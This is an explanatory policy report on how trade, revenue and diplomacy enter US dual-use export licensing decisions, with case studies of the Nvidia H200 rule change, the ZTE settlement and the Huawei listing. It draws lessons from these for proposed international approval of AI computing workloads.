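# Politics in Dual-Use Export Licensing and What It Suggests for Approving AI Workloads

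## Export licences, AI workload approval and what politicization means

An export licence is a government's permission for a company to send controlled goods, software or technology to a named recipient abroad for a stated use. Governments usually decide on applications one at a time. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Officially, reviewers judge whether a sale would endanger security, but governments have also weighed exports, revenue and relations with other states, and critics have charged that these other considerations sometimes decide the outcome. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals for international control of AI would require similar case-by-case approval of computing jobs.

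A recent American decision shows how closely the two kinds of reason can mix. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip used to train and run models, to China under a presumption of denial. This meant an application failed unless the applicant showed strong reasons for approval. Some lawyers describe the standard as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would collect 25%, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). About five weeks later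 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its facts.

Trump promised to protect national security when he announced the policy, and he wrote that it would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers" in a post quoted in Boak (2025), *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise because they believed that selling China no American chips at all would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a related argument in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American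 technology ecosystem". Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under President Obama, said it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade".

After the change, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia has since stopped shipping the licensed chips without giving a reason. It is harder to establish whether BIS would have changed its standard without the 25% payment, and the answer depends partly on what BIS is supposed to consider in licensing decisions.

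### What a licence is meant to decide

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines dual-use items broadly, as those with civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". For example, a machine tool that shapes parts for airliners may also shape parts for missiles. Chips can also serve both purposes, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* links American controls on them to Chinese policies aimed at using commercial advances in semiconductors and AI for military purposes.

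Governments license exports of dual-use items because a ban would cut off hospitals, universities and manufacturers along with armies, while free trade would leave the seller's government no way to tell these buyers apart. The purposes Congress lists in the U.S. Code include preventing acts of terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and foreign military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States.

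Much of licence review concerns the end user and the end use. The end user is the person or organisation that finally receives and uses the item, not a dealer or freight company that passes it on. The end use is what that party does with it. Officials look at who owns the buyer, whether it has ties to an army or a weapons programme, whether the stated purpose fits the type and quantity of goods, and how likely the buyer is to hand them to someone else. Some of this is on record, but for the rest officials must predict conduct in another country, largely from documents that the applicant supplies. A licence also does not cover whatever happens later. American law treats a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country as a transfer that the government may control separately.

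The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that changed the standard for the H200, shows how officials try to establish these facts. An applicant who wants case-by-case review must certify that the sale does not breach existing bans on particular end users and end uses. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, because a data centre can give outsiders remote access, which lets them use its chips over a network without possessing them. The applicant must also list any remote end users who are located in, or whose parent company is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests a sample of the chips to confirm that they perform as the application describes.

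Other conditions in the same rule have little to do with the buyer. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. BIS justifies these conditions on security grounds, saying they are meant to stop China's computing capability from exceeding America's. They also give American customers priority, and a government concerned only with domestic supply might have written much the same terms.

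### The two supplier groups

A licence requirement in one country achieves little if a buyer can get the same item from another. Congress describes multilateral controls in the U.S. Code as the most effective kind, and supplier governments have set up several groups to coordinate their rules. Most of the relevant international experience comes from two of these groups, one for nuclear goods and one for conventional arms and general dual-use technology.

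The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal association of about four dozen governments of countries that export nuclear material, equipment and technology. Supplier states formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. Its members agree on guidelines for exporting both items made specifically for nuclear use and dual-use items that could contribute to a nuclear weapons programme. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law, and the group itself issues no licences. Amending the guidelines or admitting a new member requires consensus, so any one member can block either decision.

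The Wassenaar Arrangement covers exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Some forty governments take part, including Russia but not China. They maintain common lists of items to control, change those lists by consensus, and inform one another about certain sales and refusals. The exporting government decides each licence, and other members cannot veto the sale.

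### Workload approval

A workload is a computing job, such as training an AI model or running one for users. Under workload approval, a job could run on controlled chips only after an approving body had cleared it. Supporters want a way to enforce a limit on AI development at monitored facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that if governments come to believe advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, they may agree to restrict it, but each will have a reason to cheat and will want to check on the others. One limit the paper considers is a cap on the computing power used in a single training run. Inspectors would enforce it by locating AI chips, monitoring the data centres that hold them and examining what the chips had been used for. Scher and Thiergart also discuss testing models on secure hardware that would run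 only code both sides had approved. Most of their methods check conduct against a rule, whereas workload approval would require permission in advance, as export licensing does. Their closest proposal is that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development on the basis of international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They set this idea aside as too difficult to discuss while the understanding of AI safety remains underdeveloped. With criteria that unsettled, an approving body would have wide discretion, which would leave room for considerations other than safety.

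### A definition that evidence can test

A decision is politicized, as the term is used here, when officials make it on trade, revenue, diplomatic or personal grounds but present it as a judgement about security risk. This definition is narrower and more useful than the common usage, in which "politicized" often means little more than "wrong" or "made by politicians". A government that openly lifts a control to help its exporters may be unwise, but it has not politicized the decision, because it has not disguised its reasons. Nor is a decision politicized merely because a president made it, since elected leaders can judge security risks too.

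The mildest grade of politicization consists of non-security goals written into the law, and American law contains several. In the U.S. Code, Congress directs officials to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among the controls' purposes. It also provides that national security requires American leadership in science and manufacturing, which in turn requires competitiveness in world markets. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes the balance between security and export competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades. An official who weighs lost sales under these provisions is following public instructions. The drawback is that, because the law treats competitiveness as part of national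 security, the same official can truthfully describe a commercial judgement as a security one.

The law treats revenue differently. Congress prohibited any fee "in connection with" a licence application. The government collects the 25% charge as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, and the Congressional Research Service finds it debatable whether this breaks the prohibition. Opponents can point out that the tariff and the new licensing rule arrived together. Defenders can answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to chips made in America.

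A second grade of politicization is changing the criteria in ways that serve non-security goals. Officials then apply the new criteria faithfully, so individual files may show nothing irregular. If the H200 decision was politicized at all, it belongs in this grade, because it changed the review standard, which sets whether officials should lean toward approval or denial.

The most serious grade is a decision that departs from the stated criteria. An official might approve a buyer who fails the screening requirement because a minister has promised the sale, or refuse a buyer who meets every condition to gain leverage in a tariff dispute. Such cases are the hardest to document because licensing files are usually confidential. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed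 staff to speed up approvals. That haste would fall into this grade only if it led staff to approve applications that failed the published conditions.

The test for all three grades is whether the decision would have differed if only non-security facts had changed. Security facts concern what a recipient could do with an item, how likely the item is to reach someone else, and whether a refusal would stop dangerous users from getting it. Non-security facts include what the exporter would earn, what the treasury would collect, how an unrelated negotiation is going and who asked for the favour. If changing only the non-security facts would have reversed the decision, those facts decided it. When a criterion has been changed, the test applies to the rule itself, because every licensing decision under a politicized rule may apply it correctly. When the law itself includes trade or diplomatic goals,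 a positive result shows that those goals mattered, but not that anyone misused power.

Nobody can rerun a licensing decision without the commercial reasons, so any evidence that they changed the outcome is indirect. Timing helps, especially when a restriction changes alongside a trade negotiation and no new information about risk has appeared. It also helps to compare the answers similar applicants received, and to check records of what officials said before they had to defend the result. The test will still miss some cases. If the security and commercial reasons would each have been enough alone, the decision would have been the same without the commercial one, so it passes even if the officials were thinking mainly about money.

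In the H200 case, the evidence is mixed on whether the payment changed the licensing decision. Trump announced the permission and the payment together, and he imposed the tariff the day before the licensing rule took effect. The Congressional Research Service adds that the tariff's exemptions are so broad that it may apply only to chips bound for other countries. But Trump kept Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips out of the deal, the rule caps performance, and the argument about Huawei would hold even if the government collected nothing. The payment was clearly part of the deal, but that does not prove that BIS would have kept the presumption of denial without it.

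A defender of such decisions can object that foreign policy is part of security. Alliances deter wars, and a sale that keeps a partner government friendly may do more for safety than a refusal that keeps one machine out of its factories. On this view, weighing diplomacy alongside risk is part of an official's job, and a test should not count it against them. American law supports this objection, since carrying out foreign policy is one of the purposes of the controls. But Congress has also treated the reasons for controls as distinct. The export control statute of 1979, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Export Regulation*, put national security controls, foreign policy controls and short supply controls (limits on exports of scarce goods) in separate sections.

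The strength of the objection depends on which of the three grades applies. It succeeds where the law names a diplomatic goal, and the remaining question is whether the law is a good one. It is much weaker where officials depart from their own criteria, because a diplomatic consideration that deserves weight can be added to the criteria, where applicants and legislators can see it. Cases where the government changes the criteria fall in between and are contested. A government may sincerely believe that a trade truce lowers the risk of conflict and relax a control to obtain one, and an outsider may be unable to distinguish this from selling permission. The fairest test of such a claim is how the bargain changes the danger from the item itself. A promise to admit inspectors changes that danger directly, but a promise to buy soybeans does not, so an official who relies on it should explain separately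 why it belongs in a security decision.

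## How a US export licence is decided

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President power over dual-use exports, but most of the licensing procedure comes from the older Executive Order 12981. Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, told Congress that the order would make licensing "more efficient and transparent for exporters" while protecting security and foreign policy. Congress has not made that procedure binding. In 2018 it said only that licensing should be consistent with the order, a view now in the U.S. Code, so a president could change most of the voting rules without asking Congress. In March 2026, BIS's *Part 750*, which carries out the order, still contained the order's stages.

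### From filing to recommendation

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision machine tool to an aircraft-parts factory abroad, and the government controls that model for both military and nuclear reasons. The review period starts when BIS enters the application in its licensing system. Over the next nine days, BIS checks that the company has classified the tool correctly and asks for any missing documents. It can also end the case at this point by approving the sale, announcing that it intends to refuse, or returning the application because the sale needs no licence. Otherwise, it refers the file to other departments.

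The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types. Defense concentrates on items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear items. State covers the widest range of concerns, also including missiles, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. The machine tool application would probably go to all three. Meanwhile, BIS looks at the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

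Each department has 10 days to say what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. Officials can first discuss nuclear cases in an interagency group that State chairs, and similar groups exist for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. If a department sends no adequate recommendation within 30 days, BIS may assume that it has no objection. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. This requirement helps exclude purely personal objections but does little to exclude diplomatic ones, because foreign policy is itself a legal ground for denial.

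### When the departments disagree

If Defense wants to refuse the machine tool and State wants to approve it, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency also attend but cannot vote. The applicant may present information in person. In most cases the committee's chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the recommendations and decides alone, without a committee vote. Under the order, the chair could approve the machine tool even if the other three departments had all recommended denial.

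At this stage, the committee decides on a few technologies by majority vote. The order, as reprinted in the U.S. Code, requires this for certain commercial communications satellites and for technology used in the hottest sections of aircraft engines. In 2018 Congress allowed the committee to decide by majority on "emerging or foundational technology" too, according to the U.S. Code.

A department that loses can appeal through two higher bodies to the President.

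| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | How a dissenting department appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce appointee, or a majority for the technologies above | 14 days after recommendations are due | A Senate-confirmed official writes within 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | A majority of officials at assistant secretary level from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 11 days | The head of the department writes within 5 days |
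| Export Administration Review Board | A majority of the secretaries of the same four departments | 11 days | The head of the department writes to the President within 5 days |
| President | The President | No deadline in the order | None |

Commerce chairs both higher bodies but has only one of the four votes on each, so it has the most power at the lowest level. (The Justice Department also votes on some encryption products.) The four members can split evenly, and the order has no tie-breaking rule for licences. To appeal, an engineer at the Defense Department who thinks the chair has made a mistake must persuade a Senate-confirmed official to sign a letter within five days. A further appeal requires persuading the Secretary of Defense. Senior officials have the time and goodwill for only a few such appeals, so the chair's decision probably stands in many disagreements.

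Critics can fairly ask why a department that also promotes American business should hold that position. But giving the security departments a veto would also cause problems, because it would move bargaining power from Commerce to whichever department is most willing to object. An amendment proposed in Congress would have let any one agency's view dominate how officials apply national security and foreign policy to a transaction. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warned in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the amendment "could have politicized" the committee.

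The longest permitted times for every stage, including the appeal periods, add up to 90 days, which is the order's overall limit for deciding a case or sending it to the President. A case can take much longer without breaking this limit because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while American officials check the recipient abroad, and while the government consults other governments under an international arrangement. It also stops when the State Department asks the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the item.

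If BIS decides to refuse a licence, it must write to the company within five days, giving the legal basis and, where security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind the decision. The company has 20 days to respond, perhaps by offering to change the deal. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the company then has 45 days to file an administrative appeal. Even after approving a licence, BIS may revoke it, in whole or in part, without notice.

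### Where trade and diplomacy can enter

The officials who run this process serve several goals at once. The bureau's mission is to "advance U.S. national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives", according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Besides the security and economic provisions already described, the purposes of the 2018 act include preserving "the qualitative military superiority of the United States" and strengthening the defence industry. Under the U.S. Code, officials may use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed, but Congress did not rank them, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the machine tool and both cite the statute accurately.

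Officials assess security mainly through the departments' technical reviews and checks on the buyer. Physical checks before approval are rare. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 54 pre-licence checks, against roughly 30,500 applications processed in calendar year 2025, or about one check for every 565 applications. BIS made another 1,786 checks after shipment. Most decisions therefore rest on documents and intelligence, and when those leave doubt, an official's general attitude to the buyer's country can decide the outcome.

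Foreign policy can affect a licence decision through the State Department's recommendation and, less obviously, through the assurances that State may seek from the buyer's government. Such an assurance can be a real safeguard, since the foreign government is often the only body able to monitor the factory. But requesting one also makes a single company's licence a subject of talks between two governments, and their other business may then influence the decision.

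Economic arguments become easier to make as a case moves to higher levels of review. The order requires the Export Administration Review Board, the cabinet-level body, to give "due consideration" to the domestic economy as well as to security, foreign policy and weapons proliferation. A secretary who raises lost sales there is therefore following the order. The two lower committees have no such instruction.

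Congress also built one economic test into the review of individual applications. Officials must assess how each proposed export would affect the American defence industrial base, meaning the companies and workers that supply the armed forces, and refuse a licence if the damage would be significant. Significant damage, as defined in *50 U.S.C. § 4815*, includes a loss of jobs among people whose skills are needed to keep making an item that the government is likely to buy for national security. If the machine tool would help a foreign plant replace an American supplier of fighter parts, officials could refuse the licence for that reason even if they trusted the buyer. The test can justify only a refusal, so an exporter cannot use it to defend a dangerous sale on the grounds that it would support jobs.

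BIS cannot charge application fees, so it gains nothing directly by approving more sales or favouring large ones. One drawback of this ban is that Congress must pay for staff out of general funds. GAO found that the licence review office had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, even though BIS said its workload had grown significantly. The ban also contains no reference to taxes on the goods themselves, which is why the 25% charge on AI chips is disputed.

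All of these steps apply existing rules to a particular sale. The order has no comparable series of votes for changing the rules, including review standards. In November 2026 BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, which it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff (BIS, 2026). Neither votes on ordinary licences. They may have had good reasons to lead, but the example shows that the White House can set the terms of later licensing decisions without appealing any case through the committees.

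### Getting on and off the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may send controlled items only under licence. Adding a company to the list can affect every American sale to it, whereas a licence decision concerns one proposed transaction. According to GAO, an organisation can be listed if there is reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This test is broad because it includes foreign policy, and it depends more on the organisation's conduct than on any particular item.

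The End-User Review Committee decides changes to the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Any member can propose a change, and under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone. Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked for updates in August 2026, contains the same rules.

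The difference makes sense as a precaution. If officials list a harmless company by mistake, some exporters lose business until the committee corrects the error, but officials may be unable to recover what a dangerous company buys after they remove it from the list. BIS takes the same precaution with "validated end-users", trusted foreign customers that can receive certain items without a separate licence for each shipment. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve such a customer, but a majority can remove one. Ordinary licensing lacks this precaution, since the chair of the Operating Committee can approve a sale over three objections.

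The unanimity rule also lets one department keep a company on the list for its own reasons, such as saving the removal for a future negotiation. But a department that wants the company removed can appeal to the same two higher bodies that hear licence disputes, where a majority decides, and then to the President. The rule can therefore stop officials from removing a company quietly, but a president who has promised the removal to another government can still approve it.

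The company has few rights in this process. BIS (2008) issued a rule that widened the grounds for listing and gave companies an explicit right to ask for removal. The committee must vote on the request, but it need only tell the company what it decided and that the decision is final. The company cannot use the bureau's ordinary appeal procedure.

Listed companies can still receive some US exports under licence. BIS says in its annual report that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS says it granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual situations such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. The average fell from about 44 licences a month over four years to fewer than two. BIS presents the earlier figure as evidence of "rubber-stamping", but the totals alone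 cannot establish that because they do not show what the companies bought or what conditions came with the licences.

### Secrecy and the limits on outside review

Outsiders who suspect that politics decided a case usually cannot see the file. Congress requires the government to withhold applications, licences and decisions from the public, and exempts them from freedom of information requests, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. The main justification is commercial. Justia records a case under an earlier export law in which Commerce refused to identify licence holders, saying that it had promised confidentiality and that the names, combined with other information, could reveal facts useful to competitors. A company would hesitate to tell the government exactly what it is selling, and to whom, if its rivals could find out. But the rule also lets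 the Secretary decide whether the public may see evidence about the Secretary's own department.

Congress kept wider access to licensing records for itself. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand them, so the opposition party can obtain them too. Under the U.S. Code, members may not publish confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this route to release AI chip licence records in November 2026. GAO may also see the files, but it can pass confidential material only to Congress.

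The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) made some of this reporting routine. It requires Commerce to report every year to one House and one Senate committee on applications to supply listed organisations in a specified group of countries. For each application, Commerce must give the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision. Committee staff can then compare how officials treated similar buyers. The public may see only aggregate statistics, and the reporting requirement depends on Congress funding it.

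Courts offer even less of a check. Congress excluded most export control work from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and decisions. As a result, BIS need not invite public comment before it changes a licensing rule, and an applicant cannot sue under the act to challenge a refusal as arbitrary. The President must still notify two congressional committees and explain why before amending the regulations. Clinton's executive order, by its own terms, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose application has waited for 200 days cannot rely on the order's 90-day limit in court.

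Companies have few remaining ways to challenge a decision. Congress made exceptions for certain penalty proceedings, where the accused company can get a formal hearing. The National Academies found a similar pattern under the earlier law, when enforcement actions were far easier to challenge than administrative decisions, and general legal principles might let a court examine Commerce's actions in only a few instances. A company may still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Such claims rarely help an applicant who complains that officials had the power to refuse but used it for the wrong reason, which is the usual complaint about politicization.

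Supporters of these limits argue that judges are poorly placed to assess intelligence about a foreign buyer, and that public hearings would show smugglers what the government knows. These are good reasons to protect some evidence, but weaker reasons to keep the public from learning, even years later, how many applications a department opposed and how often the chair approved them anyway.

### Licensing in numbers

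The most complete recent figures on outcomes are for fiscal year 2023, when BIS handled 37,943 applications, took an average of 38 days over each and denied 2%, according to the shipping news site Marine Link. It approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS must have returned the remaining 13% or so, nearly 5,000 applications, without action, because that is the only other way a case can end. The denial rate therefore understates the share of applications that ended without a licence, although some of the returned applications were for sales that needed no licence and others were presumably incomplete or withdrawn.

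High approval rates are weak evidence of lax review. Companies tend not to apply when they expect to be refused, especially under a presumption of denial, and officials can make a risky sale safer by attaching conditions. For the same reasons, high approval rates cannot show that security always came first.

In calendar year 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications, roughly a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. Lighter rules for close allies caused part of the drop. Applications for Australia and the United Kingdom fell by about half in early 2025 after a rule change, according to an official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). BIS's annual report does not break the 2025 total down into approvals, denials and returns, or give China's share.

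The average processing time was 62 days in 2025, up from 60 in 2024. BIS called this "significantly less" than the 90-day benchmark and noted that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews. Exporters reported much longer reviews in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In the survey, 56% of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. Companies with China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others.

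Both accounts can be true. The BIS average covers tens of thousands of completed cases, many of them presumably simple, and excludes pending applications. Trade associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed the survey, which drew only 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from semiconductor companies. CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that sales to China may raise harder security questions. The most likely explanation is that routine applications move at a tolerable pace, while those for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, especially for China, take far longer.

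GAO's 2025 audit found weaknesses that do not show up in average times. The other departments lacked ready access to all the information about an application, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions it removed were redundant or inconsistent with standard licensing provisions. That may well be right, and GAO did not report a political motive. But a department may have agreed to a sale only because of a condition, such as a limit on who could use the item. If BIS later removes that condition, the licence allows a sale that the department did not agree to.

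GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reported that bureau officials blamed "volatility in the fiscal environment". Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included giving the other departments full access to the relevant information and consulting them before changing conditions.

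### Are political decisions typical?

Cases that draw political attention are probably a small share of the total. No president or cabinet secretary can take an interest in 30,000 applications a year, and most concern sales that no foreign leader would raise at a summit. Even under Biden, the 2,100 licences for listed companies that BIS now criticises made up only about 1.4% of applications over four years, if the other years resembled fiscal 2023. The appeal procedure also limits political attention to a few cases, because each step requires a more senior official to take a personal interest.

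Counting applications can mislead, though, because a few licences may cover most of the dangerous goods. Revising one review standard, as with the H200, can also change the outcome of many applications at once. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be stuck at the final stage while staff waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders. If so, one unresolved policy question was delaying many otherwise ordinary cases. CSIS itself, however, judged the bureau's problems to be mainly administrative, and a shortage of qualified staff would cause some of the same delays.

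Long waits can also make personal access valuable. Several companies in the survey said they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to learn the status of their applications. They said they were paying for information rather than approvals, but CSIS noted that the practice disadvantages smaller companies. It also gives these lawyers regular contact with the officials who decide on applications.

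The bureau's diplomatic and licensing work overlap in the largest cases. BIS reports that it played an important role in negotiating AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and worked with the US Trade Representative to put export-control commitments into trade agreements. Such agreements can improve security, for instance when a partner promises to stop goods from reaching a third country. But officials who helped negotiate an agreement may find it hard to refuse the licences that the other government expects as a result.

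## Licences traded in negotiations: ZTE, Huawei and the US–China truce

Suppose a government stops its companies from selling a component to a foreign manufacturer because the manufacturer might pass it to an army. Factories in the manufacturer's country close, and that country's leaders offer to buy more grain if the sales resume. If the first government accepts, it gives up a security measure for a trade benefit, and the original risk returns.

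A control's value in such a bargain depends on how much it hurts the other side, which may have little to do with how much danger it prevents. Lifting a control that shuts down a phone maker can be worth more as a concession than lifting one on an obscure laboratory instrument, even if the instrument matters far more for security. Officials therefore have a reason to impose controls they expect to trade away later, and the other government has a reason to create its own so that it has something to offer in return.

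### The ZTE ban and its reversal

ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, depended on American parts. In March 2017 it agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea, making false statements and obstructing justice, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The agreement also let BIS ban exports to ZTE for seven years if the company broke its terms.

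BIS activated the suspended order denying ZTE access to US exports on 15 April 2018. ZTE had told officials that it had disciplined, or would discipline, numerous employees responsible for the violations, but it had paid them bonuses instead. ZTE (2018) replied that it regarded compliance as the foundation of its business and had set up a compliance committee under its chief executive. But it could not build most of its products without American chips and optical parts, and on 10 May it announced that it had suspended its major operations.

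Three days later President Trump wrote that he and China's President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost", he wrote, adding that the Commerce Department had instructions to "get it done" (Fortune, *Trump Says He’s Working With Xi Jinping*, 2018). The next day he said that ZTE bought many parts from American companies and that the matter was "reflective of the larger trade deal" with China, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing. The Alliance also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump was using ZTE to make China ease tariffs on American farm goods.

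The White House said Trump expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross "to exercise his independent judgment" and resolve the case on its facts, according to the television station WSVN. But Trump had already announced the outcome he wanted, so Ross had little left to decide except the terms.

Those terms were severe. ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to keep a compliance team that BIS selected and that reported to BIS. During the same period, BIS could activate a suspended ban. Ross argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) that the escrow money, the compliance team and the suspended ban would protect national security.

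This is a serious defence, because monitors inside the company could detect a new shipment to Iran. The trade talks probably affected the timing more than the terms. In April Commerce concluded that it could not trust ZTE's assurances. Trump intervened a month later, and the main development on the public record in between was that the ban was hurting the company badly.

Senators of both parties objected to the settlement and added an amendment to the annual defence bill to restore the penalties. The bill passed the Senate by 85 votes to 10, according to Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so that margin overstates the opposition to the settlement. The sponsors complained that the administration would "let ZTE off the hook in the interest of Chinese jobs", according to Senator Chris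 Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Cotton Applaud Inclusion of ZTE Amendment in NDAA*. The administration also had a diplomatic reason to settle, since it was seeking China's support in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate passes defense bill, battle looms with Trump over China's ZTE*. That is a security goal, but a different one from keeping American equipment out of Iran.

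Congress dropped the attempt to undo the ZTE settlement from the final bill, which let the company survive. Some lawmakers still said that ZTE's payments did not address the security problem, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*. In August 2018, Trump signed the bill, which also contained the Export Control Reform Act, the law that now governs dual-use licensing.

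### Huawei becomes part of the trade talks

In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei, a larger Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List with 68 of its foreign affiliates. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment that accused Huawei of causing illegal exports to Iran and deceiving the officials who enforce sanctions. Applications to supply the company faced a presumption of denial.

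Four days after the listing took effect, BIS issued a 90-day temporary licence for a narrow range of dealings, such as keeping existing networks running and supporting phones customers already owned. BIS had extended this licence twice by the time it began approving individual sales, according to FreightWaves' *Feds begin approving some export licenses for Huawei*. Further extensions kept it in force until August 2020.

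The extensions also had a domestic explanation, although they may look like concessions to China. According to comments that BIS received, as many as a quarter of American rural phone carriers used Huawei equipment, and replacing it would take time and money. All 13 companies and trade associations that commented on the licence in 2020 supported it. The other 12 comments, from individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei, the Chinese government or the licence. BIS said in its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that it had always meant the licence to be temporary, to give users time to find other suppliers.

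Trump's remarks are better evidence of bargaining. A week after the listing, he called Huawei "very dangerous" from a security and military standpoint, then immediately said he could imagine including it in a trade deal, according to a White House transcript. On 29 June, after meeting Xi in Osaka, he told reporters the two sides would leave Huawei until the end of their talks. He said he would let American companies keep selling to it in the meantime, and that China would start buying large amounts of American farm products, according to a second White House transcript.

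He gave a commercial reason for allowing the sales. American suppliers "were not exactly happy that they couldn't sell", he said, and in some cases they were the only companies with the technology. The suppliers had good reason to want the restriction lifted, but where they were the only source, there was a stronger security argument for keeping it, because a control works best when the buyer has no other supplier.

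Ross said in July that Commerce would carry out the president's decision by approving sales only where they posed no threat to national security. If officials kept to that, the promise in Osaka may have changed few outcomes, since they could already have approved such sales. The trade agreement the two governments signed in January 2020 left Huawei on the Entity List.

In May 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to some goods made outside the United States, and in August it closed gaps in that rule. A foreign factory now needed an American licence to supply a chip for Huawei's products if it made the chip with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS also ended the temporary licence, apart from a permanent exception for cybersecurity research, and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the restrictions. BIS explained that commenters had identified ways Huawei could still obtain foreign-made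 items based on American technology. Officials therefore had new information about the risk when they changed the rule.

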